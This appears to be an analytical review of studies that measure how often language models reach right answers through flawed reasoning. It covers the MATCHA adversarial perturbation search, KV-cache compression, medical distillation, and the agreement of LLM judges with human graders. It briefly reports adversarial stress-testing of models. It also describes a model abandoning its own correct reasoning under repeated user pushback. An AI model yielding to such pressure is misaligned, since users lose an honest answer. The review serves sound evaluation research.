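GPT-3.5-turbo compares the new reasoning with the model's original reasoning and returns 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Its prompt lists four criteria: whether the new reasoning is logically coherent compared with the original, how much it differs from the original, whether the mathematics is correct, and whether the statements are factual. The judge is also instructed to ignore text from another question and not to penalise self-checking. A separate calculator program catches most arithmetic errors.

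Jiang and colleagues sort the flawed reasoning they found into four types:

- **Wrong calculation:** in the doughnut problem, Mistral-7B divided 16 by 4 and got 12, which happens to be the right answer to the original question.
- **Wrong reasoning:** asked whether Holy Saturday 2019 had special significance to pot smokers, Mistral-7B correctly said yes. But it explained that they often smoke at Easter, when the real reason is that the day fell on April 20, a date associated with cannabis.
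- **Wrong information:** asked whether Sophists would have made good lawyers, Llama-3-8B said yes and then discussed Sophocles, the playwright.
- **Unrelated information:** asked whether Woody Allen awaits the Second Coming, Llama-3-8B correctly said no and then repeated "is a joke" dozens of times.

Most of these are plain failures, but the judge's method could also produce false alarms. The second criterion counts difference from the original against the new reasoning, while the search is designed to make the reasoning as different as possible. The judge may therefore penalise a valid explanation that takes another route. This is a common weakness of comparison with a reference solution, and here the reference may itself be flawed, because MATCHA checks that the original answer is right but assumes that the original reasoning is sound. The judge may pass new reasoning that repeats an error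 in the original, or penalise new reasoning that corrects it.

In a published example about a race between a tortoise and a Chicago "L" train, the judge correctly rejected reasoning that compared the tortoise with the fastest human instead of the train. It wrongly accepted another version that compared the tortoise with the train but claimed that the fastest tortoise runs at 10 mph, which is many times too fast.

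The judge can also fail sound reasoning because of text that follows the solution. The models could write up to 256 tokens, and they sometimes finished early and carried on with something else. In a question about flour, one model correctly worked out 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 cups and then began discussing a problem about trees from the examples in its prompt. The judge marked the reasoning as wrong, although it had been instructed to ignore such text, and Jiang and colleagues present this as a correct verdict. In their prompt, they also instruct the judge to fail a solution that correctly finds 16 − 6 = 10 and then counts from 1 to 106. Such text is a defect in the output, but the calculation before it still supports the answer.

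The answer check was also sometimes wrong. Of the 11 successes listed in the study's appendix, two have wrong answers: 15 puppies instead of 12, and an average heel height of 3.2 inches instead of 3. Both should count as lost answers. The appendix examples were selected, so they don't show how common this mistake was.

Jiang and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts on reasoning with human verdicts for 50 examples from each dataset. The verdicts matched on 74% of examples for SingleEq, 88% for GSM8K and 78% for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no commonsense questions. With so few examples, the 95% confidence interval for SingleEq runs from about 60% to 84%. The agreement rate also doesn't separate missed flaws from false alarms, which have opposite effects on the measured gap (explained in a later section).

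In the embedding-level search, false alarms can also accumulate. The judge grades the reasoning up to five times per question, and the search stops at the first 0. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of sound reasoning each time, and the errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of sound cases by the fifth round. The real figure was much lower in at least one test. About 350 of the questions that Mistral-7B answered correctly on SingleEq went through all five rounds, and the judge flagged none of them. But the changes may have had so little effect that the judge was comparing nearly identical texts.

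### Three outcomes

Each question that the model first answered correctly ends in one of three ways, which the study expresses as percentages:

- **Unattackable rate (UR):** the answer stays right and the judge passes the reasoning.
- **Success rate (SR):** the answer stays right but the judge finds the reasoning flawed. The "success" is the search's.
- **Wrong rate (WR):** the answer becomes wrong.

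The three rates sum to 100% because each answer is either wrong (WR), right with reasoning the judge passes (UR), or right with reasoning the judge fails (SR). In the token-level test of Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, UR was 39.0% and SR was 14.7%, which leaves 46.3% for WR. The model therefore kept 53.7% of its right answers (39.0 + 14.7), and the judge found flawed reasoning behind 27.4% of these (14.7/53.7).

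SR is therefore the gap, in percentage points, after the change. Calling all of it a robustness gap assumes the gap was zero before the change. Nobody graded the original reasoning, and the assumption is doubtful for weak models because Xia and colleagues often found flawed steps behind such models' right answers.

### Results by model and dataset

The table gives the embedding-level results as percentages, in the order UR, SR and WR. Jiang and colleagues used all 508 questions from SingleEq, all 1,319 from the GSM8K test set and a sample of 500 from StrategyQA.

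| Model | SingleEq | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.9 / 5.1 / 70.0 | 41.8 / 10.8 / 47.4 | 21.2 / 29.7 / 49.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.3 / 0.0 / 11.7 | 63.6 / 18.5 / 17.9 | 79.7 / 2.8 / 17.5 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 70.6 / 2.2 / 27.2 | 54.6 / 13.1 / 32.3 | 77.2 / 2.1 / 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.9 / 0.5 / 97.6 | 46.8 / 1.8 / 51.4 | 18.3 / 24.0 / 57.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 20.6 / 6.1 / 73.3 | 59.3 / 6.4 / 34.3 | 10.0 / 33.1 / 56.9 |

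Despite the study's title, the answers were not very robust. In 14 of the 15 cases, the model lost its right answer more often than it kept the answer with flawed reasoning. WR averaged 44% and SR averaged 10%.

Jiang and colleagues use UR to measure robust reasoning, but UR also falls when answers become wrong. They note that more accurate models such as Qwen2.5-7B have lower UR and suggest that training for accuracy may make a model's internal representations more fragile. On SingleEq, however, Qwen2.5-7B's UR was only 1.9% almost entirely because 97.6% of its right answers became wrong. About ten stayed right, too few to say much about the reasoning behind them.

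The study concludes that multi-step and commonsense tasks are more vulnerable than "logical" ones. None of the three datasets tests formal logic, so "logical" appears to refer to the one-step arithmetic in SingleEq, which the study compares with multi-step arithmetic and commonsense questions.

Even this narrower comparison has mixed support. All five models had a higher SR on GSM8K than on SingleEq, but as a share of the right answers each model kept, flawed reasoning was more common on GSM8K for only three of them. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, that share was 9.7% on GSM8K and 22.8% on SingleEq. UR averaged 53% on GSM8K and 41% on SingleEq, which, contrary to the SR results, would make the multi-step problems more robust.

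Jiang and colleagues also set a different limit ε on the size of the changes for each dataset: 0.02 for SingleEq, 0.005 for GSM8K and 0.03 for StrategyQA. They chose values that gave good success rates on Llama-3-8B. At larger values, the model lost more of its right answers, and SR was usually highest at intermediate values. Some of the differences between datasets, and between Llama-3-8B and the other models, may therefore come from these settings.

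StrategyQA has the highest rates of flawed reasoning. The judge found flaws behind 58% of the right answers that Llama-3-8B kept, 57% for Qwen2.5-7B and 77% for DeepSeek-R1-7B, but only about 3% for Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta. The yes-or-no format is a simpler explanation for the three high rates than fragile commonsense reasoning, though that is also possible. A model that can no longer parse a yes-or-no question will still be right about half the time. Llama-3-8B, for example, wrote gibberish about Woody Allen and still gave the right answer. On arithmetic, such a model would almost always be wrong, and the case would count towards WR instead. DeepSeek-R1-7B got only 56.2% of the original StrategyQA questions right, so many of its right answers may have been guesses from the start.

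### Comparison with random insertion

Inserting random text alone produces some flawed reasoning. To see how much the search adds, Jiang and colleagues compared several token-level methods on GSM8K with Llama-3-8B. GCG, an existing method that adds an optimised string to the end of a prompt, used MATCHA's objective here. The last two columns are derived from the published UR and SR.

| Method | UR | SR | WR | Kept answers judged flawed |
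|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertion | 49.1% | 10.0% | 40.9% | 16.9% |
| GCG | 65.4% | 12.7% | 21.9% | 16.3% |
| MATCHA, random locations | 36.0% | 12.2% | 51.8% | 25.3% |
| MATCHA, L_c only | 41.5% | 13.0% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| MATCHA, full | 39.0% | 14.7% | 46.3% | 27.4% |

Random insertion gives an SR of 10.0%, about two thirds of full MATCHA's 14.7%. The 10.0% is a useful baseline because it includes the judge's false alarms and any flaws present before the change. The search adds about 5 points, a modest but probably real effect, since the published margins are 0.6 points for random insertion and 2.4 for full MATCHA.

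The evidence that each part of the method helps is weaker. With L_c alone, which rewards only a change in the reasoning, SR is 13.0%. Adding L_a, the term meant to protect the answer, raises SR by 1.7 points, less than the margin of 2.4. L_a also did not visibly protect the answers, since WR was 46.3% with it and 45.5% without. One possible reason is that L_a covers all the text up to the end of the answer, so the answer's few tokens contribute little to it.

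### Larger models and later tests

Jiang and colleagues also gave the successful token-level questions to two closed models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. Some of the questions had the same effect on these models, more often for GSM8K than for SingleEq and at broadly similar rates for both models. This suggests that the altered questions don't only exploit quirks of the model used to find them. But a garbled number can confuse any reader, so the effect could also have carried over because some questions had changed in meaning. When GPT-3.5-turbo was tested, it was also the judge.

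As of December 2026, nobody appears to have replicated the study. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites it but does not repeat the experiment. An exact replication is also getting harder. In mid-2025, Microsoft's *model retirements* page listed the version of GPT-3.5-turbo used as the judge for retirement from Azure in November 2025. The five open models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now well behind the best systems, so their rates are not estimates for current models.

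A useful replication would compare reasoning first with answering first. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for models that answer questions about images. It found that order, model size, fine-tuning and the type of task all affected accuracy and faithfulness. Only larger models could reliably reason first, while answering first led to fewer formatting errors. A small model's results in one order may therefore be a poor guide to a large model's results in the other.

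*Fragile Reasoning*, by Han, Rizk and Santosh, is the closest later test on GSM8K and used Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In 677 problems, they changed only the names or the way the numbers were written, which preserves the meaning far better than inserting random tokens. The models still changed their answers on 28.8% to 45.1% of the problems, and rewriting the numbers had more effect than changing the names. This supports the finding that small changes easily disrupt these models. But Han and colleagues counted changed answers and did not grade the reasoning, so their result can't confirm how often an answer stays right while the reasoning behind it is flawed.

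## Other ways of measuring the gap and what they found

MATCHA searches for changes to a question that spoil a model's reasoning. Other studies grade ordinary outputs on unchanged questions, or change the model's memory, its training or the conversation around the question. Their headline figures range from about 4% to 100%, and much of that range comes from differences in what they count.

### Compressing the model's memory

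A model's KV cache grows with every token it reads or writes. In the August 2026 study by Ai and colleagues, the median chain of thought for an AIME question was 11,850 tokens long, and the cache was about 2 gigabytes. Eviction methods shrink the cache by discarding the entries for most tokens, while quantization keeps every entry at lower precision. Ai and colleagues tested ten eviction methods and one quantization method, KIVI, mainly on Qwen3-8B.

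A model that works with a compressed cache from the start may reason differently, and it may also lose access to what it has already written. Fixed-trace replay isolates the second effect:

1. The uncompressed model works on the question, and the experimenters save its full reasoning.
2. Each compression method receives the same question and the same reasoning. It compresses the cache entries for the reasoning and leaves those for the question intact.
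3. The model continues from the end of the reasoning and writes its final solution and answer.

The eviction methods kept 256 tokens, about 2% of a median AIME trace. Every method started from the same text, so differences between the final solutions reflect what each method kept.

Ai and colleagues gave the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, the correct answer and had it label the model's answer and reasoning separately. They report both the gap in points and the share of right answers with flawed reasoning. On AIME, the method SnapKV raised the gap from 3.0 to 33.0 points. StreamingLLM's gap was only 4.8 points because it got few answers right, but 23.5% of those right answers had flawed reasoning. The table gives accuracy, then the share of right answers with flawed reasoning.

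| Method | AIME 2024–26 | GPQA-Diamond | MedCalc-Bench | RULER QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 67.4% / 4.3% | 57.7% / 42.3% | 43.8% / 6.2% | 78.9% / 13.4% |
| KIVI (quantization) | 67.4% / 4.5% | 58.8% / 55.5% | 44.0% / 8.6% | 64.3% / 17.6% |
| SnapKV | 50.0% / 65.5% | 56.7% / 76.9% | 40.0% / 13.3% | 59.5% / 29.0% |
| LagKV | 36.3% / 48.3% | 57.9% / 90.2% | 41.5% / 13.4% | 31.1% / 57.1% |
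| StreamingLLM | 20.0% / 23.5% | 46.8% / 64.2% | 37.2% / 14.2% | 32.7% / 77.4% |

GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions, MedCalc-Bench has 1,100 clinical calculations, and RULER QA has 500 questions about facts scattered through long texts. On GPQA-Diamond, LagKV matched the uncompressed model's accuracy, but 90.2% of its right answers failed the reasoning check. Some failed because they gave no justification, which the grading rule counts as a flaw. Ai and colleagues say this was common in LagKV's outputs. KIVI was close to the uncompressed model on AIME, but the share of its right answers that failed the check was 13 points higher on GPQA-Diamond, and its accuracy was almost 15 points lower on RULER QA. Ai and colleagues nonetheless describe KIVI's results as close to the uncompressed model's.

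The matched-answer analysis from the first section keeps only questions that both models got right and that the uncompressed model reasoned about soundly. On AIME, SnapKV's reasoning was flawed on 64.8% of these questions, compared with 4.2% for KIVI. Some solutions would fail a second grading by chance, but KIVI's low figure suggests that this effect is small. The analysis is less useful for comparing eviction methods. KNorm, another eviction method, had a flawed-reasoning rate of 15.4%, but it answered only 15.2% of AIME questions correctly. The questions it got right were probably easy ones that the model could solve again from the question alone.

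### Why the rankings diverged

Developers often choose a compression method by its accuracy. To see whether this also selects for sound reasoning, Ai and colleagues ranked the methods by accuracy and by soundness of reasoning, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was −0.95 on the 2026 AIME, −0.20 on GPQA-Diamond, +0.31 on MedCalc-Bench and +0.61 on RULER.

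Their explanation is that compression can preserve a mathematical answer while losing its derivation. A long trace often contains summaries and answer-like statements near its end, and methods that favour prominent or recent tokens tend to keep these. The derivation is spread over thousands of tokens, most of which are lost. The model then gives the right answer and makes up a justification. On AIME, 94% of SnapKV's right answers with flawed reasoning showed this pattern, compared with 58% for the uncompressed model. On GPQA-Diamond, the model can also guess an option. On RULER, however, the answer depends on specific facts in a distant part of the text, so a method that loses the evidence usually loses the answer too.

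With about ten methods, a rank correlation must exceed roughly 0.6 in absolute value to be distinguishable from chance. AIME is therefore the only clear reversal, RULER is borderline, and the GPQA-Diamond figure is compatible with no relationship. Compression was also more severe on some tasks than others. The 256 tokens covered about 20% of a median MedCalc trace, which may partly explain the smaller effects on that task.

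Ai and colleagues also inserted false answers into the saved reasoning. In one trace leading to the correct answer of 70, they added a sentence giving the answer as 69. The uncompressed model still answered 70, but it answered 69 under LagKV and 137 under HeadKV. On the 2026 AIME, methods with higher accuracy resisted such insertions better (rank correlation +0.92). Accuracy therefore predicted this resistance well, even though it was a poor predictor of whether the written solution was sound.

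The largest effects may not occur in ordinary use. When the model worked with a compressed cache from the start and a larger budget of 2,048 tokens, it answered 8 of the 30 questions on the 2026 AIME correctly with either SnapKV or HeadKV, always with sound reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, the flawed share was 25.3% with SnapKV and 31.1% with HeadKV, close to the 23.7% without compression. The uncompressed model's share had been 42.3% in the main experiment, so the figure can vary considerably between tests even without compression.

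### Sound steps that miss the question

A solution can fail even if every step is true. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, September 2026) calls this a local-global gap. Reasoning is locally sound if the supplied passages or earlier steps support each step, and globally sufficient if it addresses the question and establishes the stated answer. One question in the study asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. Qwen3-8B correctly found that *Moonstruck*'s director was born in 1926 and *Please Give*'s in 1960, but it answered *Please Give*.

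One study collected 2,598 responses from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B to 866 multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages. Two people labelled each response, and a third settled disagreements. They classed 145 responses (5.6%) as locally sound but globally insufficient. Of these, 69 established the correct answer and then gave a different one, 51 pursued the wrong target, and 25 stopped before reaching a conclusion.

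Only 13 of the 145 responses had right answers, so the local-global gap is mostly separate from the gap between accuracy and sound reasoning. In the same labels, accuracy was 81.4%, and 73.7% of responses were both locally sound and globally sufficient. That leaves a gap of 7.7 points, or about 200 right answers with flawed reasoning, most of which contained at least one unsupported step.

Chu and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the same responses. Its failure rate was 2.16 points higher than the human one for local soundness, and 0.12 points higher both for whether the reasoning addressed the question and for whether it established the stated answer. The local-global gap was 5.27% by the judge's labels and 5.58% by the human labels. These figures are close partly because the judge's errors partly offset each other, as it missed 19 of the 145 cases people had identified and added 11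 others. By the judge's labels, the gap between accuracy and fully sound reasoning would be about 9.3 points instead of 7.7.

Tools that only check claims against evidence did much worse. At thresholds that wrongly flagged no more than about 5% of sound responses, the best of three such tools caught 11.0% of the local-global cases. A judge that checked whether the reasoning pursued the right target caught 66.7% of the cases that went off target.

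### ConceptARC and the intended rule

ConceptARC is a set of puzzles that test abstract concepts such as "inside and outside". The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a model attempted 160 puzzles three times each, and a separate judge scored the model's understanding of the concept from its reasoning alone. The judge's score did not match the correctness of the answer in 38% of the 480 attempts.

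That 38% includes both right answers from flawed reasoning and wrong answers despite sound understanding. Because it combines the two, it doesn't show whether accuracy mostly overstates understanding, as in the first kind of case, or understates it, as in the second.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 ConceptARC tasks and graded the models' stated rules by hand. With grids written as numbers, o3 got up to 77.1% right, compared with 73.0% for people who saw images. But the models' rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's did. With images and no software tools, o3's accuracy fell to between 5.6% and 6.7%, yet many of the models' rules were still correct. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts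 when the grids were given as text and understated it when they were given as images.

The results also depend on how a flaw is defined. In one puzzle, the solver should return the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colours, sort them by their numerical codes and take the second, which fitted the examples and produced the right grid. Beger and colleagues put it in a separate category for rules that work but miss the intended idea. Such a rule would pass if the judge checked only whether it fits the examples, but would probably fail a test of conceptual understanding. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) applies a similar standard to science benchmarks and counts invalid shortcuts that bypass the ability under test. Its countermeasures lowered the reported accuracy of frontier models by varying amounts.

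Testing models on more grids per task can replace the judge. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. Models could fail this way because they use a rule that works only sometimes or because they apply the right rule carelessly. A model that knew the right rule but made mistakes on 5% of grids would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

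### Medical training that raised accuracy and worsened reasoning

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, the teacher. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical solutions by DeepSeek-V3.2 and tested it on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The student's accuracy, based on its most common answer in 64 attempts at each question, rose from 74.7% to 84.4% after training. The share of its reasoning steps with factual errors also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, although the teacher's was only 17.3%. The judge, Kimi-K2.6, checked one step at a time using the question and the correct answer, and was told to ignore tone and confidence.

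The voting makes the two results easier to reconcile. The student's accuracy with a single answer rose by only 3.4 points. On most of the questions where voting gave the right answer only after training, the correct option had already been the untrained model's second most common answer, so a modest shift in the votes was enough to change the winner. Jiang, Peng and colleagues suggest that the student learned to write like an expert without learning to support each claim. The answer is a single letter, so it does little to constrain the explanation.

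On the 784 questions that the student got right both before and after training, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, so harder questions don't explain the increase. In an answer-blind test on 500 questions, it rose from 28.8% to 46.2%. It also rose with all the other judges and prompts, by 7.7 to 19.8 points. A clinical expert who graded 150 steps without knowing their source found error rates of 27.4% before training, 40.7% after it and 2.4% for the teacher.

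The effect depends on the student model. Larger Qwen3 models showed smaller increases, and Llama-3.1-8B showed an increase of about 14 points. Mistral-7B's reasoning started out much weaker and improved. Chu and colleagues found a partly similar pattern in multi-hop questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on checked solutions raised both accuracy and the share of responses with sound steps, but it also raised the average local-global gap from 5.4% to more than 10%.

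### Sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer

In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) give models logical operators with made-up names, such as BLIF, and define each with a truth table. The model then works through a chain such as ((A BLIF B) BLIF C) BLIF D. A program can check every step, so the test doesn't need an LLM judge.

On chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong. In all 31, its steps were correct and led to "True", but it gave "False" as the answer. When the researchers showed Claude these solutions in new conversations and asked for the result of the last step, it read all 31 correctly. In chains that mixed operators, 17 of 19 errors were of the same kind.

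Claude's accuracy dropped on chains of seven operations but recovered at eight, and GPT-4o made no errors at seven. A prompt that made Claude look up each step in the truth table eliminated its errors. The 100% figure covers only wrong answers. Rao and colleagues don't report the step check for the 419 right answers, so the experiment can't show how many of those had flawed steps.

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tests models under pressure from the user. After a model answers a question, it faces eight rounds of objections, such as "Are you sure?", with no new evidence. In one example about tonsils, Qwen3-32B's reasoning again concluded that the answer was C, but the model then answered D. The judge, also Qwen3-32B, extracts only the conclusion of the reasoning, so "correct reasoning" means reasoning that reaches the correct conclusion.

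Li and colleagues looked at the first time each right answer became wrong. On two multiple-choice datasets, Qwen3-32B's reasoning still reached the correct answer in about 50% of these cases with its thinking mode, which writes reasoning separately from the answer, and in 13% to 15% without it. They conclude that separate reasoning creates the mismatch, but these percentages exaggerate the contrast because fewer right answers became wrong with thinking. On the general-knowledge dataset, 12.0% became wrong with thinking and 30.1% without. Multiplying these rates by the mismatch rates gives about 6% and 4% of the original right answers.

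### How a net figure hides both directions

When the gap is measured as accuracy minus the share of outputs with sound reasoning, right answers with unsound reasoning and wrong answers with sound reasoning cancel out, as in the first section's worked example. Chu and colleagues' human labels show how much this can matter. The table below uses their counts and assumes that fully sound reasoning always led to the right answer, as their definitions imply.

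| Standard for the reasoning | Right answer, reasoning fails | Wrong answer, reasoning passes | Accuracy minus pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step has support | 187 (7.2%) | 132 (5.1%) | +2.1 points |
| Reasoning addresses the question and establishes the stated answer | 28 (1.1%) | 199 (7.7%) | −6.6 points |
| Both | 200 (7.7%) | 0 | +7.7 points |

In the first row, the net difference is 2.1 points, but 319 responses, or 12.3% of the total, were mismatches. In the second, most of the 199 wrong answers followed consistently from false or unsupported claims, so the negative result doesn't show that the models reason better than they answer.

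### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The headline figures are shares of different things:

| Study | Share of what | Grader | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues, AIME | Right answers | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.3% uncompressed, 65.5% with SnapKV |
| Chu and colleagues | All responses | People | 5.6% |
| *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* | All attempts, both directions | LLM judge | 38% |
| Jiang, Peng and colleagues | Steps | Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% before training, 50.3% after |
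| Li and colleagues | Right answers that became wrong | Qwen3-32B | About 50% |
| Rao and colleagues | Wrong answers | Program | 100% |

Comparisons within a single study can separate the effects of the task, the definition and the judge. Chu and colleagues, for example, used the same judge and definitions to evaluate Qwen3-8B on several datasets. The gap between accuracy and fully sound reasoning was 1.8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 23.1 points on MuSiQue. The judge was stricter than people on MuSiQue, but only by about 4 points across the three models, so most of the difference comes from the task.

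Changing only the definition moved the net difference in the table of human labels from −6.6 to +7.7 points, with the same responses and graders. In the medical study, changing only the prompt of one judge, GLM-4-32B, reduced the measured increase in errors from 14.3 to 7.7 points.

Comparisons between studies usually mix all three, and a difference in unit alone can reverse a ranking. After distillation, 37.5% of the steps behind the medical student model's right answers contained errors. SnapKV's figure on AIME was 65.5%, but it counts whole solutions, not steps. The student's solutions averaged seven steps, so if errors were independent, about 96% of those solutions would contain at least one error. Errors probably cluster, so the true share is likely to be lower, but the step rate alone isn't enough to tell whether it is above or below 65.5%.

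## How far judges agree with human graders

Most of the percentages in the last section came from LLM judges. To check a judge, researchers have people grade some of the same outputs and then compare the labels. Published results range from near-perfect agreement to little better than chance. These results are hard to interpret without knowing which statistic the researchers used and how many flawed outputs their sample contained.

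### Five measures of agreement

Suppose two graders read the same 100 chains of thought and label each one sound or flawed:

| | Grader B: sound | Grader B: flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: sound | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| Grader A: flawed | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of outputs to which both graders give the same label, here 94%. MATCHA's agreement figures (74% to 88%) are percent agreement. When flaws are rare, this measure can be high even if a grader misses them. A grader who passed everything would agree with grader A 95% of the time, more often than grader B does.

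Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader assigned labels at random in the same proportions as before. Both graders pass 95% of the chains, so p_e = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 and κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The value is low because the graders agree on only two of the eight chains that at least one of them flagged. But kappa also falls as flaws become rarer, even if the graders are just as skilled, so a low kappa may reflect either a poor judge or a sample with few flaws.

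Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders, missing labels, and rating scales, where a one-point difference counts less than a three-point difference. For the two graders above, alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.0955, or about 0.37 again. Rare flaws lower it in the same way.

Gwet's AC1 has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, p_e = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of outputs that the graders call flawed. In the example, π is 0.05, p_e is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.93. AC1 is much more stable than kappa when one label is far more common than the other, but it can give a useless judge a high score. The grader who passes everything has a kappa of 0 with grader A but an AC1 of 0.95, which is higher than grader B's.

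Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so calculating it requires treating one grader as correct. If we treat grader A as correct, grader B catches 2 of 5 flawed chains and passes 92 of 95 sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 68%. A grader that passes everything or flags everything scores 50%. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of solutions when it graded without the reference answer. It caught 97.2% of the flawed solutions but passed only 7.8% of the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy was 52.5%.

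When flaws are rare, balanced accuracy can hide how little evidence there is about sensitivity. Catching two of five flaws is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 5% to 85%. Balanced accuracy can also hide a large number of false alarms. The next table shows this for a judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on three sets of outputs.

| Share of outputs truly flawed | Agreement with the truth | Kappa | AC1 | Balanced accuracy | Flags that are correct |
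|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 85% | 89% |
| 20% | 88% | 0.65 | 0.82 | 85% | 67% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.39 | 0.87 | 85% | 30% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows, but as flaws become rarer, percent agreement and AC1 rise, kappa falls by almost half, and most of the judge's flags become false alarms. No single column is enough to describe a judge, but a reader can calculate all of them from the four counts in a two-by-two table like the first one.

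### Strong agreement on whether reasoning is correct

In the KV-compression study, a graduate-level researcher graded 400 outputs that Claude Sonnet 4 had also graded, 100 from each of the four tasks. Ai and colleagues report that the two agreed on 94.6% of the outputs, with a kappa of 0.89. Kappa ranged from 0.87 on AIME to 0.91 on RULER. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a kappa of 0.91 with the same researcher. A second person graded 50 of the outputs and agreed with the researcher on 96%.

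The 94.6% agreement is almost the same as the worked example's 94%, but kappa is 0.89 here and was only 0.37 there because the samples differ. These figures imply chance agreement of about 51%, so the sample here must have contained roughly as many flawed outputs as sound ones. Ai and colleagues had selected outputs to cover every compression method, right and wrong answers, and both of the judge's preliminary verdicts.

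They did not report agreement for right answers alone, the figure that matters for the gap. Wrong answers are easier to grade because the judge had the correct answer and a wrong result usually means flawed reasoning. Suppose half of the 400 outputs had wrong answers and the graders agreed on all of those. The 22 or so disagreements would then all be among the 200 right answers, and agreement on those would be 89%. If half of those right answers had flawed reasoning, kappa would be about 0.78, which is still good.

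Most disagreements involved reasoning that was partly correct. In one clinical calculation, the model worked out a patient's body mass index as about 18.1, wrote that this was within the normal range of 18.5 to 24.9, and reached the right value for kidney function. Claude passed the reasoning, but the human grader failed it because 18.1 is below 18.5, although the mistake did not change the answer.

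### Weak agreement on the kind of failure

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) compared a language-model judge with native speakers on school mathematics problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5 graded solutions from twelve models, and native speakers graded 179 of the same solutions. The two agreed on whether the answer was right in 97.8% of cases, with a kappa of 0.93. All four disagreements came from text that had been cut short.

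The graders also labeled solutions in which a model notices an important part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. On the 142 answers that the native speakers had marked wrong, the judge and the person agreed on this label 50.7% of the time, compared with 45.7% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.09. Both applied the label to 38 and neither to 34, but the judge alone applied it to 56 and the person alone to 14. The low kappa here isn't due to the label being rare, because about half of all the labels were positive. AC1 was even lower, at 0.015.

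To test whether the label was too vague to apply consistently, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language grade the same 142 solutions. The second group marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the two groups agreed 83.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66, while neither group's kappa with the judge exceeded 0.094.

Claude Sonnet 5 then graded the solutions again using the instructions written for people. On the 106 solutions to which both the model and the second group gave a definite label, kappa between them rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Kappa between the model's new and original verdicts was only 0.20. Under the original prompt, the judge had a slightly broader definition and no example, had to look for evidence of several kinds of failure at once, and was told to grade against the reference answer. The experiment changed all four together, so it can't show which mattered most. People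 and the judge may also agree more under the new instructions because the shared example led them to the same narrow reading of the label.

Faulty questions added to the disagreement. Two problems concerned spotted puppies, but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. One translated question led to an answer of 11%, while the answer key still gave 89%. Across 32 solutions to these translations, the judge applied the failure label 27 times, and the two groups of people applied it 4 and 8 times. In the whole sample, the judge applied the label 1.81 times as often as the first group did. Excluding both problems in every language lowered the ratio to 1.17, but kappa was still only 0.18.

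All these failure labels concern wrong answers, so the study doesn't measure how well a judge finds flawed reasoning behind correct answers. Its main lesson is that the prompt matters, because changing it took the same model from almost no agreement with people to about as much as people had with each other.

### Ratings of legal reasoning

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLM judges agreed with each other more than with human graders. GPT-5.4 assessed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights in four steps, asking whether the state had interfered with expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether its aim was legitimate and whether it was necessary. Three senior law students and three LLM judges then rated how fully GPT-5.4 had argued each step, from 1 to 5, using the Court's own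 assessment as a reference.

The judges agreed with each other more than the students did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). Each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

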